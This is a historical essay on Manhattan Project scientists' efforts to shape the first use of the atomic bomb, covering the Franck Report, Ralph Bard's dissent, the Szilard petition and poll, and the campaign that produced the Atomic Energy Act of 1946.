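The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. The panel ended by saying that scientists had no special competence to solve the political and military problems the bomb raised. Franck's committee had made a similar disclaimer, but its members thought their knowledge obliged them to speak.

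On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision of three weeks earlier that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant with other buildings around it. The members had been more specific on 31 May. They had wanted the greatest possible psychological effect, and had agreed that the best target would be a vital plant that employed many workers and stood among their houses. On 21 June they accepted part of the Panel's advice about allies by recommending that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at their coming conference. They also recommended cancelling Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement.

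Even a favourable vote might not have changed much. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, recalled in Johnson (1989), *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson did not ask for the committee's opinion on using the bomb, because he considered that a question for himself and General Marshall to take to the President. Arneson was speaking 44 years later, and the committee did give an opinion, but his account agrees with Stimson's description of the committee as advisory.

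### Who read the report

The Franck Report addressed its suggestions to the Interim Committee. The surviving documents show clearly that the committee's deputy chairman, George Harrison, knew the report's argument, but they show much less about whether the other members did.

| Person or group | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur Compton | Read it, since he criticised its contents in his note of 12 June |
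| George Harrison | Summarised its main arguments for Stimson on 26 June |
| Henry Stimson | Was sent Compton's note and Harrison's summary; whether he saw the report itself is uncertain |
| Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence | Described similar views on 16 June; whether they had studied the full text is unclear |
| Other Interim Committee members | Had the Panel's short account of the scientists' views; no sign that they read the report |
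| Truman | No sign that he saw it |

Harrison's summary reached Stimson's office five days after the committee had made its decision. The surviving original is the second of six copies and is in the files of Harrison and Harvey Bundy, another of Stimson's aides. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. He recalled that they could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction.

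Stimson had already heard the report's main arguments. Bush and Conant had warned him about an arms race in 1944, and on 6 June, before the report was finished, he told Truman he was worried that bombing cities would damage the country's reputation. According to Burr, the two men agreed at the same meeting that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Stimson shared the scientists' concern for America's reputation but still wanted to use the bomb in bargaining. On 31 May the Interim Committee had likewise concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead in atomic weapons in case relations with other countries got worse. A careful reading would have shown Stimson and the committee that the Franck Report opposed this policy, but there is little reason to think it would have changed their minds.

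### What the censors removed

The public first read the report in a censored form. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it, as part of the scientists' campaign for civilian control. The Manhattan Project gave him eight changes to make, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had helped found, printed the censored version that May. Wellerstein compared it with the original.

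Some of the changes may have had a technical reason. The censors removed references to thorium, whose importance to the project was probably still secret, and changed a description of the bomb from "a million times" more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times. Wellerstein thinks the larger number may have hinted too strongly at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes were purely political. The censors deleted statements that the way the world learned of the bomb might have fateful importance and that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an international agreement. They also cut the closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy, and changed a statement that "military tacticians" should not make the decision alone to refer instead to considerations of military tactics.

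Someone had crossed out one sentence in ink and typed over it, and Wellerstein could not read it on microfilm. In 2014 he found an original in the National Archives. As far as he could tell, the Franck Report had warned that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though he was not completely sure of the word "nascent". The sentence contained no secret that could have mattered in 1946, and Wellerstein suspects that the deletions were mostly about the political debates then under way over domestic and international control.

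The published wording differs in other places too, and nobody has established who made all the changes. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), a later edited text, omits the doubt about whether the first bombs could break Japan's will. It also makes the proposed American statement after a demonstration more guarded. In the original, which Stimson's office received, the United States is ready to renounce the bomb and to join others in supervising it, while in the edited text it will renounce the bomb only if other nations do the same. None of this censorship affected the decision of June 1945, because it all happened afterwards.

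### Would a demonstration have worked?

In his 1947 article, Stimson gave the practical case against a demonstration. The bomb might fail, and he thought nothing would hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than a public warning followed by a dud. The test in New Mexico could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at the right height. He also thought the United States had no bombs to waste.

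The risk of a dud was real, but it depended on how the bomb was demonstrated. Franck's committee had suggested a desert or a barren island, where the Army could have exploded a bomb on a tower, as it did in New Mexico on 16 July. This would have shown the weapon's power without the added risk of dropping it from an aircraft, but Japanese officers could have pointed out that it did not show the Americans could deliver one.

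Bombs were scarce. In April Groves had told Truman to expect one bomb of the simpler type around 1 August and one of the plutonium type later that month. A demonstration would have used up a large part of the supply, though this mattered only if the government was in a hurry. The military planned to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November, so there was time to try a demonstration and build more bombs before then. But the fighting and conventional bombing would have gone on killing people in the meantime, and the report offered no way to weigh those deaths against a better chance of postwar agreement.

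The Panel's main objection was that a demonstration would not make Japan surrender, and the events of August give that objection some support. Emperor Hirohito chose surrender at meetings on 9 and 14 August, after the destruction of Hiroshima, a Soviet declaration of war and the bombing of Nagasaki. Japan's leaders did not surrender immediately after losing a city, so an explosion on an empty island seems unlikely to have persuaded them by itself. Historians still disagree about how much each event contributed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

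Franck's committee, however, had proposed a demonstration mainly to make an international agreement more likely, and Japan's reaction was secondary. The Interim Committee had asked its Panel only whether a demonstration would end the war. The Panel's answer could therefore be correct and still barely address the report's central claim, which was about trust between the great powers. The four physicists touched on that claim when they endorsed the view that military use would improve international prospects, but they gave little argument for this.

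That argument may have been the one in Compton's covering note, that people would not take the danger seriously until they had seen the bomb used. Szilard had believed much the same in January 1944. Burr cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who points out that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviet Union. The scientists thought the shock would make the Soviet leaders distrustful, while the advisers hoped it would make them easier to deal with.

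### Ralph Bard's dissent

Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, made the only recorded dissent from inside the Interim Committee, six days after the meeting of 21 June. In Bard (1945), *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy*, he asked the government to give Japan two or three days' warning before using the bomb. He wrote that he had felt this way since he first had contact with the programme, mainly because of America's position as a great humanitarian nation and its people's sense of fair play.

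Bard also thought the Japanese government might be looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American representatives meet Japanese ones on the coast of China after the coming Allied conference. The Americans could explain the Soviet Union's position, give some information about the bomb, and offer whatever assurances Truman would make about the Emperor and the treatment of Japan after surrender. Bard admitted that nobody could estimate the chances of success. "The only way to find out is to try it out," he wrote, and he saw little to lose.

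He was partly right about Japan. In mid-July American codebreakers read messages in which Japan's foreign minister sought Soviet help to end the war. They also showed that he rejected unconditional surrender, so a meeting on the China coast might have failed unless Truman offered better terms. Other officials wanted Truman to offer them. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, had urged him on 13 June to make clear that Japan could keep its emperor, and a draft of the Allied proclamation to Japan included that promise. Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July, was inclined to reject the promise.

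Bard's proposal was easier to act on than the Franck Report. It required no demonstration, no system of international control and no long delay, and it came from a member of the committee. Harrison passed it to Stimson on 28 June, but the plan to attack without a specific warning did not change. Some accounts say that Bard also put his case to Truman, who replied that he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, Bard later denied that the meeting took place, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

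## The Szilard petition, July 1945

By the end of June 1945 the Interim Committee had twice advised using the bomb without warning, and Leo Szilard no longer expected to change the government's mind. He asked his colleagues to sign a petition to President Truman. Seventy people at the Met Lab, including Szilard, signed the final version, and scientists at Oak Ridge signed their own petition. The papers took thirteen days to get from Szilard to Stimson's office and went no further.

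Howard Gest, who signed a petition at Oak Ridge as a young researcher, later traced the papers through the National Archives. His paper, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Szilard's recollection of how the petition began. The Army suddenly prohibited telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and Szilard took this as a sign that a test was close. He thought the time had come for scientists to go on record, on moral grounds, against bombing Japanese cities.

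Szilard explained the petition to colleagues at the other sites in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945). He conceded that the petition had little chance of influencing events. He had left out arguments of expediency because they needed a full analysis of the postwar situation, which would not fit in a short petition. He pointed out that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives by speaking, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He also argued that because the public did not know there was a choice to make, the few people who did know had a greater duty to state their position.

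### The versions of 3 July and 17 July

*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), the version dated 3 July, described atomic bombs as "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". It said that American air raids on Japan used the same methods Americans had condemned when Germany bombed English cities. It ended by asking Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war".

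The body of the petition was less absolute than this request. The signers objected to an attack at least until the United States had announced its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. If Japan still refused, they wrote, the United States might have to re-examine its position on using the bomb. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed. Instead of submitting this version, Szilard rewrote it to win wider support.

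The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in this war unless the United States had published its terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan refused, it asked Truman to decide the question himself, in light of the petition and his other moral responsibilities. Szilard dropped the comparison with Germany and the phrase about annihilating cities. He added a warning that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, American cities would be in continuous danger of sudden destruction. He wrote that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint", and that ignoring that obligation would make the weapons harder to control later. This was close to the central argument of the Franck Report, so the petition no longer rested on moral considerations alone.

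The softer wording gained eleven signatures, but Szilard gave up the claim that destroying a city this way was wrong in itself. The petition was also easier to grant, because its demands were now mainly about procedure. Truman could have accepted it without giving up the bomb, and the government could come close to meeting it without changing its plans. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". Burr recounts that Japan's prime minister apparently told journalists his government could only ignore it. An official could have argued that these events satisfied the petition's first request. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed, since the Allies had not said whether Japan could keep its emperor.

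The change of wording made no difference to the officials who shelved the petition. In a May 1946 memorandum, Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, said the petition urged that the bomb not be used in the present war. Gest calls this a blatant distortion of the final text.

### Who signed in Chicago

Secondary sources disagree about how many people signed and where they worked. Some give 67 or 68 names, and others divide 70 signers between Chicago and Oak Ridge. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition of 17 July, lists 70 signers including Szilard and places all of them at the Met Lab in Chicago. He took their job titles mainly from two lists in the same archival file.

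By those titles, about twenty of the signers were physicists, about twenty were chemists, and a dozen worked in biology or health. The senior signers included Walter Bartky, an assistant director who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes; Eugene Wigner, one of the project's leading physicists; and Austin Brues, who directed the biology division. But twenty of the 70 had titles such as junior chemist, junior physicist or research assistant, and two were soldiers. Szilard and J. J. Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who signed. Franck, Rabinowitch and Seaborg, who had made a similar case a month before, did not sign.

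The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that compartmentalization also limited the number of possible signers, because many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, where people signed it until the Army put a stop to it. The journalist Peter Wyden, whom Gest quotes, wrote that a colonel "bawled out" Wigner because the text implied that the bomb was nearly ready. Wyden put the number of signatures at 88, but Gest found 67 in the archives.

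Those 67 people, all from the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, had signed a different text. They wrote that the weapon's power placed a special moral obligation on the United States in introducing it. They recommended that the government describe and demonstrate the bomb, and give the Japanese time to consider the consequences of fighting on, before using it "without restriction". They did not ask for published surrender terms. They also claimed that a demonstration would make the weapon more effective in the war, which Szilard had not argued. Gest counts a third petition in the same file, dated 13 July, with 18 signatures, which brings his total for the three to about 152. He found no evidence that Szilard ever learned how many people at Oak Ridge had supported him.

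Petitions in favour of using the bomb are harder to trace. All three petitions in Gest's count asked for restraint. On 25 July Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's Oak Ridge district for Groves, wrote that Szilard had provoked "the other petitions", and that the papers taken together generally supported the plans for using the weapon. This suggests that some scientists had organised in favour of using it, but the evidence Nichols gave for general support was a poll.

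Nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked for help from Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian who later led the push for the hydrogen bomb, but Teller refused. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no protest could "save our souls". He had joined because the problems interested him. He would quit if Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, but he doubted he would start protesting. He did not believe anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to make the facts public so that everyone would see that the next war would be fatal, and for that purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also thought that the accident of having built the bomb gave scientists no right to a voice in its use. He believed that right belonged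 to the people as a whole, once the government had lifted the secrecy.

Teller's position left nobody outside the government with a say in the bomb's first use, because the public could not take up this responsibility until afterward. Szilard had also started from the public's ignorance of the bomb, but concluded that the scientists had to speak in the meantime.

Teller later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by saying that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. Documents from 1945 suggest that he needed less persuading than this. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, reports that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a handwritten note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least in the main points. Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer had banned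 the petition from Los Alamos, but Gest concludes that he only dissuaded Teller. Either way, Teller was the only person known to have been asked to circulate it there, and he had decided against it.

Some people at the laboratory might have signed. The chemist Lilli Hornig heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, although she believed the military had made its decision long before.

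### The poll of 150 scientists

While the petition was circulating, Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to find out what the staff thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes the procedure. Daniels took extracts from Compton's letter to eight section chiefs, who showed the questions to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

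| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
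| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The date of the poll is uncertain. Daniels wrote that it took place on Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the poll before the New Mexico test of 16 July, which would make Thursday 12 July a likely date.

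Both sides could claim the result because most voters chose something between immediate use and no use. Nichols quoted only the first two options in his letter of 25 July, and in a 1987 book he added them together to say that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding the third option, which also allowed full use if Japan held out, gives 87 percent for some kind of military use. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* says that somebody manipulated the figures to produce the 87 percent. On the other side, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third options in 1960 and found 72 percent for a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Mitchell (2021), in *The First Nuclear Protest*, puts support for a demonstration at over 80 percent, which requires adding the fourth option as well.

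Much depends on what a "military demonstration in Japan" meant, and Daniels did not define it. Some voters may have pictured an explosion over open country, and others an attack on a military base. The words "before full use" imply something short of destroying a city. Even if Hiroshima counts as the demonstration, the government's plan did not match the second option, because the order to the air force called for further bombs as soon as they were ready and did not provide for a pause in which Japan could reconsider. Only the 23 people who chose the first option had clearly endorsed a plan like the government's.

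The question was also vague. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They’d Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe*, it asked how the United States should use "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. It did not mention the postwar arms race, the main concern of both Szilard and Franck.

### From Szilard to Stimson's office

Szilard wanted to send the petition directly to the White House, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He put a copy in a sealed envelope addressed to the President and asked that only the person authorised to open Truman's mail open it. Truman was by then at Potsdam, near Berlin, meeting Churchill and Stalin. The dates below come from Gest's account of the petition and Burr's documents on the attack.

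| Date | The petition | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 July | Szilard dates the final version 17 July | Groves writes a report on the New Mexico test for Stimson, who is at Potsdam |
| 19 July | Szilard gives the papers to Compton | |
| 21–22 July | On its way from Compton to Nichols | Truman has received Groves's report; General Marshall, at Potsdam, asks for a draft order |
| 24 July | Not yet sent to Groves | A draft written by Groves goes to Potsdam for approval |
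| 25 July | Nichols sends the papers to Groves | Stimson approves the order, and General Thomas Handy signs it in Washington |
| 26 July | With Groves | The Allies issue the Potsdam Declaration |
| 30 July | With Groves | Groves sends Marshall the schedule for delivering the bombs |
| 1 August | Groves's office delivers the papers to Stimson's office | |
| 6 August | In a secret file | The air force bombs Hiroshima |

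Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to control scientists who had political ideas and to confine them to proper channels. Groves then held the papers for a week. No document explains why, but he was drafting the strike order while the papers were on their way to him, so he knew how little time was left. Gest concludes that Groves did not want to risk "meddling scientists" influencing the President.

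Stimson's assistant Harrison put the papers in the secret file. Gest is inconsistent about whether Stimson could have seen them. He writes in one place that Stimson was still in Europe on 1 August, and in another that he returned on 30 July. When Gest examined the file decades later, he found Szilard's envelope roughly torn open, with no marks of official receipt. It contained a single page with twelve signatures.

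Arneson's 1946 memorandum gave three reasons for not sending the papers to the White House: the proper authorities had already settled the question of use, the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country.

The first reason was accurate by 1 August, since the strike order was a week old, but the order had not existed when Szilard handed over the petition. The second is doubtful, because the Panel had endorsed immediate use, so it could hardly speak for the petitioners. The third is the weakest. Groves's report on the test, dated 18 July, had reached Truman at Potsdam by 21 July, so a petition sent with the same urgency on 19 July could have arrived before Handy signed the order.

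### Groves's inquiries and the lists of signers

On 4 July, the day Szilard wrote to colleagues that they could protest without serious risk, Groves was looking for evidence against him. Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell to ask what he and Szilard had discussed when they met in Washington in May 1943 (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*; Groves, 1945). If Szilard had mentioned secret information, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government. In his letter, Groves complained about security and did not mention the petition. He had also been angry with Szilard since Szilard's visit to Byrnes, so the timing alone does not prove that the petition prompted the inquiry.

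The evidence about the other signers is less direct. The two archival lists that supplied their job titles are both headed "July 17, 1945" but are otherwise undated. Dannen thinks, based on details in them, that one was compiled in late 1945 and the other in late 1946. They sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date a signer left the project. Dannen considers it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for administrative retaliation.

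The lists show that someone was still tracking the signers more than a year after the war, but not what anyone did with the information. The compilers may have wanted to know whom to punish, or only how much weight the signatures would carry if the petition became public. Departure dates by themselves are weak evidence of retaliation, because many scientists left the project for universities after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few signers went on working in the weapons industry, because many could not get clearance and others had moral objections. This account is consistent with retaliation, but it does not link any refusal of clearance to the lists.

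### The fight over publication

After the bombings, Szilard tried to make the petition public. He told the responsible officer that he intended to declassify it himself. Groves's office then telephoned to say that the general wanted it reclassified as secret. Szilard refused to act on a telephone call and asked for a letter explaining why, since the text contained no secrets. He received a three-page reply stamped "Secret". The officer said he did not know what was in Groves's mind, but assumed the concern was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project before the war ended, which might have slowed the work. His explanation concerned the project's reputation, although the power to classify was meant to protect military information.

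The petition stayed secret for more than a decade. Gest dates its declassification to September 1958, while Mitchell says the early 1960s. The stamp on the cover letter may explain the difference, because it cites a Defense Department directive of 27 September 1958 and also has a second date, 3 November 1961. Stimson defended the bombing in print in 1947 without mentioning the petition. Szilard had expected little from it except a public record of dissent, and reclassifying it defeated that aim.

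### Could prompt delivery have mattered?

Mitchell overstates the case in calling the petition virtually the only real attempt to stop Truman from using the bomb. The Franck Report and Bard's memorandum were also attempts to limit its use, and the petition's final version allowed for an attack. Prompt delivery could still have mattered if Truman's choice was open, but historians disagree about whether it was.

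Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made "a real decision", choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Alperovitz thinks Truman's advisers knew of alternatives, including more flexible surrender terms. On this view, a petition asking for detailed terms would have addressed a question that was still open in the third week of July.

Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's "decision" as one not to override existing plans. In their view, there was no single moment when Truman weighed whether to use the bomb, so the petition had no decision to influence. Bernstein writes of the petition that by 1945 "the momentum was too great" for anyone to reverse events. Gest, who had signed it hoping at least to keep the bomb away from inhabited cities, agrees. Truman himself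 later told a press conference that it had not been "any decision that you had to worry about", and compared the bomb to a bigger gun.

Stimson's efforts at Potsdam are a useful test of what could still be changed, because he had advantages the petitioners lacked. He was a senior minister, he was in the same place as the President, and he was not opposing the bomb. As Burr shows, he persuaded Truman to take Kyoto, Japan's old capital, off the target list by arguing that destroying it might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union. But he could not persuade Truman to keep a promise about the emperor in the Potsdam Declaration. Truman would only agree that the Allies might convey such an assurance later through diplomatic channels. The published terms, which were the petition's concern, were therefore much harder to change than individual targets.

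Truman would also have been unreceptive to a petition that reached Potsdam around 22 July. Stimson recorded that news of the test had left him "tremendously pepped up". The best argument that the petition could have had some effect is based on how Truman understood the targets. In his diary at Potsdam he described them as military objectives, and Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, think that he either did not grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself. A blunt statement from the people who had built the bomb might have made that view of the targets harder to hold. Szilard's 3 July version had included such a statement, in the sentence about annihilating cities, but he removed it to get more signatures.

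## The campaign for civilian control, 1945–1946

The bombing of Hiroshima made the project public, and Congress soon had to decide who would run it in peacetime. Scientists could now argue with officials publicly, and this time they got much of what they asked for. They helped defeat the bill the War Department wanted and pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the bomb to a civilian agency. But the Act set no limit on how a president could use the bomb.

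### The May–Johnson bill

The Interim Committee's official duties had included recommending postwar legislation. General Kenneth Royall, a War Department official, and William Marbury, a private lawyer, worked with the committee on a draft. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they meant it to ensure maximum security and keep the military in control long after the war. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the resulting bill on 3 October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

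The bill would have given control over every form of atomic energy to a nine-member commission, on which military officers could have served alongside civilians. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine (Garisto, *December 1945*, 2021). Groves, Bush and Conant told the House of Representatives that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse.

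Opponents said the bill meant military control, which was partly unfair. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, told a House committee on 9 October that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency. He added that his department wanted to be relieved of it, according to a photograph caption at the Truman Library (1945). Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, also calls the label "not entirely true". But the bill allowed military officers to serve on the commission, and scientists who had spent years under Groves expected military control to continue.

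Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, found the bill acceptable. TIME reported that Oppenheimer supported it halfheartedly and insisted that total control should not be the "pattern for the future", because gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics". Years later, answering charges against him in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, he described the bill as an interim measure that would have brought about a necessary transition without delay. By then he had reason to present his past carefully, but TIME had reported the same reluctance in 1945.

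Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge would not accept the bill even as a stopgap. According to Atomic Archive, they had tolerated military control of research during the war but thought it unacceptable in peacetime. Franck had warned in a memorandum that April that the secrecy rules would become "intolerable" if they set scientists' consciences as citizens against their oath of secrecy. Rank probably also contributed to the split. Oppenheimer and Lawrence could expect officials to consult them under almost any arrangement, but junior scientists would face the restrictions without that access.

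### How the scientists organised

The Army had helped create its own opposition by gathering scientists in a few large laboratories, which, as Garisto points out, connected them more closely than ever before. That autumn, scientists in Chicago sent telegrams about the bill to Los Alamos, and researchers at Oak Ridge telephoned colleagues in New York. The movement also drew on prewar labour activism. Unemployment during the Depression had politicised many scientists, and in 1938 some of them started the American Association of Scientific Workers, which was close to being a trade union.

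Scientists at the main sites formed associations. Those at Los Alamos found it hardest to agree, because many were loyal to Oppenheimer. "There is no unanimity of opinion here yet," the physicist William Higinbotham wrote to the Chicago group on 16 October. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. The associations then joined as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon admitted scientists from outside the project and became the Federation of American Scientists. Higinbotham ran its Washington office.

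The scientists testified at hearings, dined with politicians and wrote for the newspapers. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some of them talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. It also reported that the House Military Affairs Committee, flooded with their protests, had begun to overhaul the May–Johnson bill. An allied group, the National Committee on Atomic Information, helped the scientists reach civic, religious and labour organisations.

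Garisto lists the movement's three main arguments: civilians should control atomic energy, secrecy would damage science, and the world needed international control of atomic weapons. None of these was a rule about when the United States could use the bomb. This probably helped the movement recruit members. Most of the project's scientists had at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they could join Szilard in opposing the bill without agreeing with him about Japan.

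### The McMahon bill and the spy scare

Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill before the end of November. By then the scientists had an ally in Brien McMahon, a new and ambitious senator from Connecticut. After Senator Arthur Vandenberg failed to set up a joint committee, McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy with himself as chairman. He held daily hearings, and on 20 December he introduced his own bill, which was meant to prevent military control and supported "the dissemination of scientific and technical information".

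On 2 February 1946 Truman wrote to McMahon that the commission should consist only of civilians. He cited the additional technical information and "expressions of public opinion developed at the hearings" that he had received since October (Truman Library, 1946). He did not say whose opinions had counted most, but the scientists had led the attack on the War Department's bill, which he had endorsed four months earlier. None of the wartime appeals had produced a comparable change in a president's position.

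Groves testified against the new bill. According to Atomic Archive, he objected to the bill's weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full-time, because he thought more eminent people would accept part-time posts.

News of Soviet espionage helped the supporters of military control. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring that had reached the Canadian branch of the atomic project. The public learned of it only in February 1946, after a Washington columnist reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets. *Notes for Chapter Nine*, the source notes to the history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites a suggestion that Groves may have leaked the story. If he did, the head of wartime security used a leak to influence Congress, but the evidence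 supports only a suspicion.

The scare put the scientists on the defensive. The FBI suspected the National Committee on Atomic Information of Communist connections. To head off suspicion, Higinbotham secretly met FBI agents every week at a coffee shop on 14th Street to brief them on the group's activities. In the Senate, the spy case led to tighter secrecy provisions. It also strengthened the argument for giving the armed forces a say, and an amendment by Vandenberg gave them one by creating a Military Liaison Committee.

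The Senate passed the amended bill unanimously on 1 June 1946. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### What the Act provided

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) established the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it the Army's bombs, plants, materials and technical records. The table compares the Act's main provisions with what the scientists had campaigned for.

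| Subject | What the Act provided | Result for the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Five full-time members, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Won |
| Ownership | The AEC owned all fissile material and every plant able to make enough for a bomb | Won: a civilian agency took over from the Army |
| Research | The AEC had to support outside research, and its contracts could not restrict publication beyond what the law required | Won |
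| Treaties | Any later international agreement would override conflicting parts of the Act | Won, but of value only if countries reached an agreement |
| Military role | A Military Liaison Committee, and a serving officer as head of the AEC's Division of Military Application | Partly lost |
| Information | All data on weapons, fissile material and atomic power were secret until the AEC released them | Lost |
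| Penalties | Up to death for passing secrets with intent to injure the United States | Lost |
| Clearance | An FBI investigation of each person's "character, associations, and loyalty" | Lost |

The Act did not expressly require the commissioners to be civilians, but it barred them from any other employment, and older laws restricted military officers from holding civil posts. Congress waived those laws only for the head of the Division of Military Application. The President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so he could not lawfully dismiss one for giving unwelcome advice. The Act also provided for a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, which in 1949 opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb.

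The Military Liaison Committee, made up of officials from the War and Navy Departments, was less powerful than the scientists had feared. It gave the armed forces full information but no veto over the AEC. The AEC had to consult the committee on everything the committee itself considered related to military applications, including the storage of bombs and control of information about them. If the committee objected to something the AEC did or failed to do, it could take the matter to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy. Either of them could appeal to the President, whose decision was final.

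The secrecy provisions were a much worse defeat. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Everything in the category was secret, whoever had discovered it, until the AEC judged it safe to publish. A university physicist working without government money could in principle produce information that was secret from the start. A history of classification published by the Federation of American Scientists describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls, and as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

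The Act's penalties were harsher than those Garisto reports for the May–Johnson bill. His figures, ten years and $10,000, match only the Act's lowest level, for people who had reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. People who meant to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years. For those who meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. A scientist who spoke carelessly was in less danger than these figures suggest, because each offence required intent or at least reason to expect such harm or help, and only the Attorney General could order a prosecution. But the Espionage Act still applied, and losing clearance could end a career without a trial.

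These rules also made it harder to object to future uses of the bomb. Restricted data included the "utilization" of weapons, so scientists who learned that the government planned to use one could not lawfully have told the public. The scientists had won peacetime control for civilians, but they still worked under the kind of secrecy that had made it hard to organise in 1945.

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, told The Harvard Crimson that the bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control, and that much would depend on whom the President appointed. He was right about the appointments, since David Lilienthal, the first chairman, fought hard to keep the bombs in civilian hands and later commissioners fought less.

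### Truman takes control of use

Truman had reserved the decision to use the bomb for himself a year before he signed the Act. The strike order of July 1945 still allowed further attacks. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told General Marshall in a memorandum that the next bomb would be ready to ship on 12 or 13 August, ahead of schedule. The air force could drop it in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President" (Marshall Foundation, *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President*, 2023).

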